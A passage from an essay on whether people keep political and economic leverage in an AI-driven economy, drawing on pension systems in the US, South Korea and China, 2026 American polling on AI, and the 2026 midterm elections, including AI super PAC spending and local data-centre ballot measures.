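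Some groups have votes but few of these other protections. The United States pays Supplemental Security Income to old, blind and disabled people who have very little money, whether or not they ever worked. In 2026 the maximum federal payment for one person is $994 a month, less than half of the roughly $2,070 the average retired worker receives from Social Security. A single recipient may hold no more than $2,000 in savings, a limit Congress has not raised since 1989. There are fewer recipients than retired workers, and they probably vote less, which may explain part of the difference.

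South Korea's national pension began only in 1988, so many of today's old people never built up much of a pension, and nearly 40 per cent of people over 65 are poor by the OECD's measure. But they vote, and before the 2012 presidential election Park Geun-hye promised every older person a basic pension. After winning, she introduced one for the poorest 70 per cent of older people. It now pays up to about 350,000 won ($240) a month, which is not enough to live on. Votes alone got these people a regular income, but it is far smaller than the one French workers earned by contributing for forty years.

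In an economy run by AI, most adults might be in the older Koreans' position, with votes but little savings and no record of contributions. Pensioners are a minority who need the support of people still at work, but people living on benefits would be most of the electorate, and companies and their owners would pay most of the cost. A government would find it hard to refuse so large a majority as long as elections decided who governed, but fewer people would be able to stop a government that ignored the result.

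### Pensioners who cannot vote their government out

China pays pensions to about 300 million people, although its leaders do not face competitive elections. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) found that between 1960 and 1990 dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies of similar age and income. If that still holds, pensions do not depend mainly on the vote. But every government in the study needed its people's work, so the result does not show what a dictatorship would do without that need.

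The distribution of pensions in China fits the argument about leverage rather well. Retired employees of urban firms receive more than 3,000 yuan a month on average, and retired officials receive more than that. Old people in the countryside, most of them farmers, typically get between 200 and 300 yuan. In 2025 the government raised their minimum by 20 yuan, to 143 yuan, or about $20. Officials and factory workers could do the state much more harm than elderly farmers can, though the gap also reflects how much each group and its employers paid in.

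Chinese pensioners can protest, at some risk. In February 2023 thousands gathered in Wuhan after the city cut the monthly payments into their medical accounts. The police detained some protesters, and the reform went ahead.

The following year China raised its retirement age for the first time since the 1950s. Its legislature approved the change within days of receiving the plan. The retirement age will rise from 60 to 63 for men, and from 50 to 55 or from 55 to 58 for women. No prime minister lost office over the reform, but the leadership had discussed it for more than ten years and is phasing it in over fifteen, presumably because it feared public anger. This fear of unrest still gives old people some protection, but automated police could weaken that fear, and nothing in the Chinese system would then replace the protection.

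### What Americans want done about AI

Voters can use their power over AI while they still have jobs and pay taxes. In a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast, at 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and as many wanted it to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

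In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already found that 63 per cent of Americans held this view.

It is less clear what an ageing electorate would do about AI, because polls conflict on whether older people are more cautious about it than younger ones. Retired people may welcome AI because they have no job to lose, and those whose savings are in shares gain when AI companies prosper. In YouGov (2026), 18 per cent of Americans aged 45 and over thought the pace of AI was about right, compared with 28 per cent of younger adults. In a Fox News poll, however, voters over 65 were more willing than those under 30 to push ahead. That question mentioned competition with China, which may matter more to older voters. Majorities of every age group urged caution in both polls.

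Turning such opinions into policy takes a party that voters trust to act on them. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026, and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view is safer because the swing was so broad that Democrats won in places as different as Kansas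 and South Carolina, and because a party can run advertisements about an issue without that issue changing many votes.

The AI industry's election spending achieved little. Super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI-related money on races for 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

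Spending by Leading the Future's opponents did not always succeed either. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help Alex Bores, the co-author of a New York AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but to a rival who also campaigned on AI safety. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to use their wealth to shape policy. These results suggest that voters can still resist that influence, but they are weak evidence about a future in which the companies are many times richer.

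Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a much stronger AI law than seemed possible before the election. By his early count, the Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so President Trump could block almost anything.

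Voters had a more direct effect on data centres, choosing to restrict or ban them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Their main worries were electricity bills, local control and land use (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). They were using their bargaining power, though few seem to have been thinking about it. An AI company may not need a town's workers, but it needs the town's land and permission, which residents can refuse whether or not they have jobs.

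The cost of the next best option limits the town's leverage, as it does for the bakery's driver. If building elsewhere would cost a company $20 million more, the town can hope for at most $20 million in lower bills or local taxes. When many places refuse at once, another site becomes harder to find. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of planned new data centre capacity in the United States. Companies could still build abroad, where other governments may welcome them.

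Some of the winners also want to change how data centres are taxed. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, has called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group projects will cost about $3.3 billion. A campaigner in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while saying it had no money for their schools.
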